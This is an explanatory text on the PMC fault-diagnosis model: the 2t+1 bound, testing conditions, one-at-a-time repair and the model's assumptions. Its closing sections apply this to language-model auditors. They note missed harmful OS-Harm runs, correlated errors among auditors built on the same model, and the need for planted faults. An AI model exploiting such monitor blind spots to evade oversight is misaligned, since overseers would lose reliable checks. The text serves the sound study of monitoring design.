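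In Preparata and colleagues' model, each unit tests some of the others and reports each one as sound or faulty. Sound units always report correctly, but faulty units may not. Someone outside the group collects the reports and knows that at most *t* units are faulty. Preparata and colleagues proved that identifying all the faulty units requires at least 2*t* + 1 units, so that the sound ones are always in the majority.

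Four units are not enough to identify two faulty ones. Suppose A and B pass each other and fail C and D, while C and D pass each other and fail A and B. The reports would look the same whichever pair was faulty.

If 2*t* + 1 units all test one another and at most *t* are faulty, at least *t* + 1 are sound, and these all pass one another. A group whose members all pass one another cannot contain both sound and faulty units, because a sound member would have failed a faulty one. A group of *t* + 1 is too large to be entirely faulty, so its members must all be sound, and their reports identify every faulty unit.

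Each unit needs at least *t* others to test it, though not every pair has to test each other. With fewer testers, all of them could be faulty, leaving no reliable report about the unit. *Characterization of Connection Assignment of Diagnosable Systems* (Hakimi and Amin, 1974) showed that these two conditions are sufficient if no two units test each other.

An operator who can replace one unit at a time needs fewer tests. Suppose five units sit in a ring and each tests the next. Unit 5 reports unit 1 as faulty, unit 1 reports unit 2 as faulty, and every other test passes. If there are at most two faults, unit 1 must be faulty, but unit 2 may or may not be. The operator can replace unit 1 and run the tests again. This takes five tests per round, whereas identifying both faults in a single round would take ten.

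The theorem depends on strong assumptions. *Hybrid Fault diagnosis capability analysis of Hypercubes under the PMC model* (2017) lists two more: the connections between units cannot fail, and the units' faults are permanent. An intermittent fault might disappear during the test.

Language-model auditors do not meet the requirement that a sound tester is always right. The state reader missed more than a third of the harmful OS-Harm runs without any sign of a malfunction. Such auditors may also exceed the limit on the number of faults. Three auditors can identify one faulty member, but if all three use the same model, a single weakness can make them all wrong, and they will then pass one another. Using models from different vendors only partly reduces this risk, because their errors also overlap.

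Even if the assumptions hold, two auditors cannot work out which of them is faulty by testing each other. When they disagree, someone has to inspect the state or test both auditors on a planted fault, for which the correct verdict is known.
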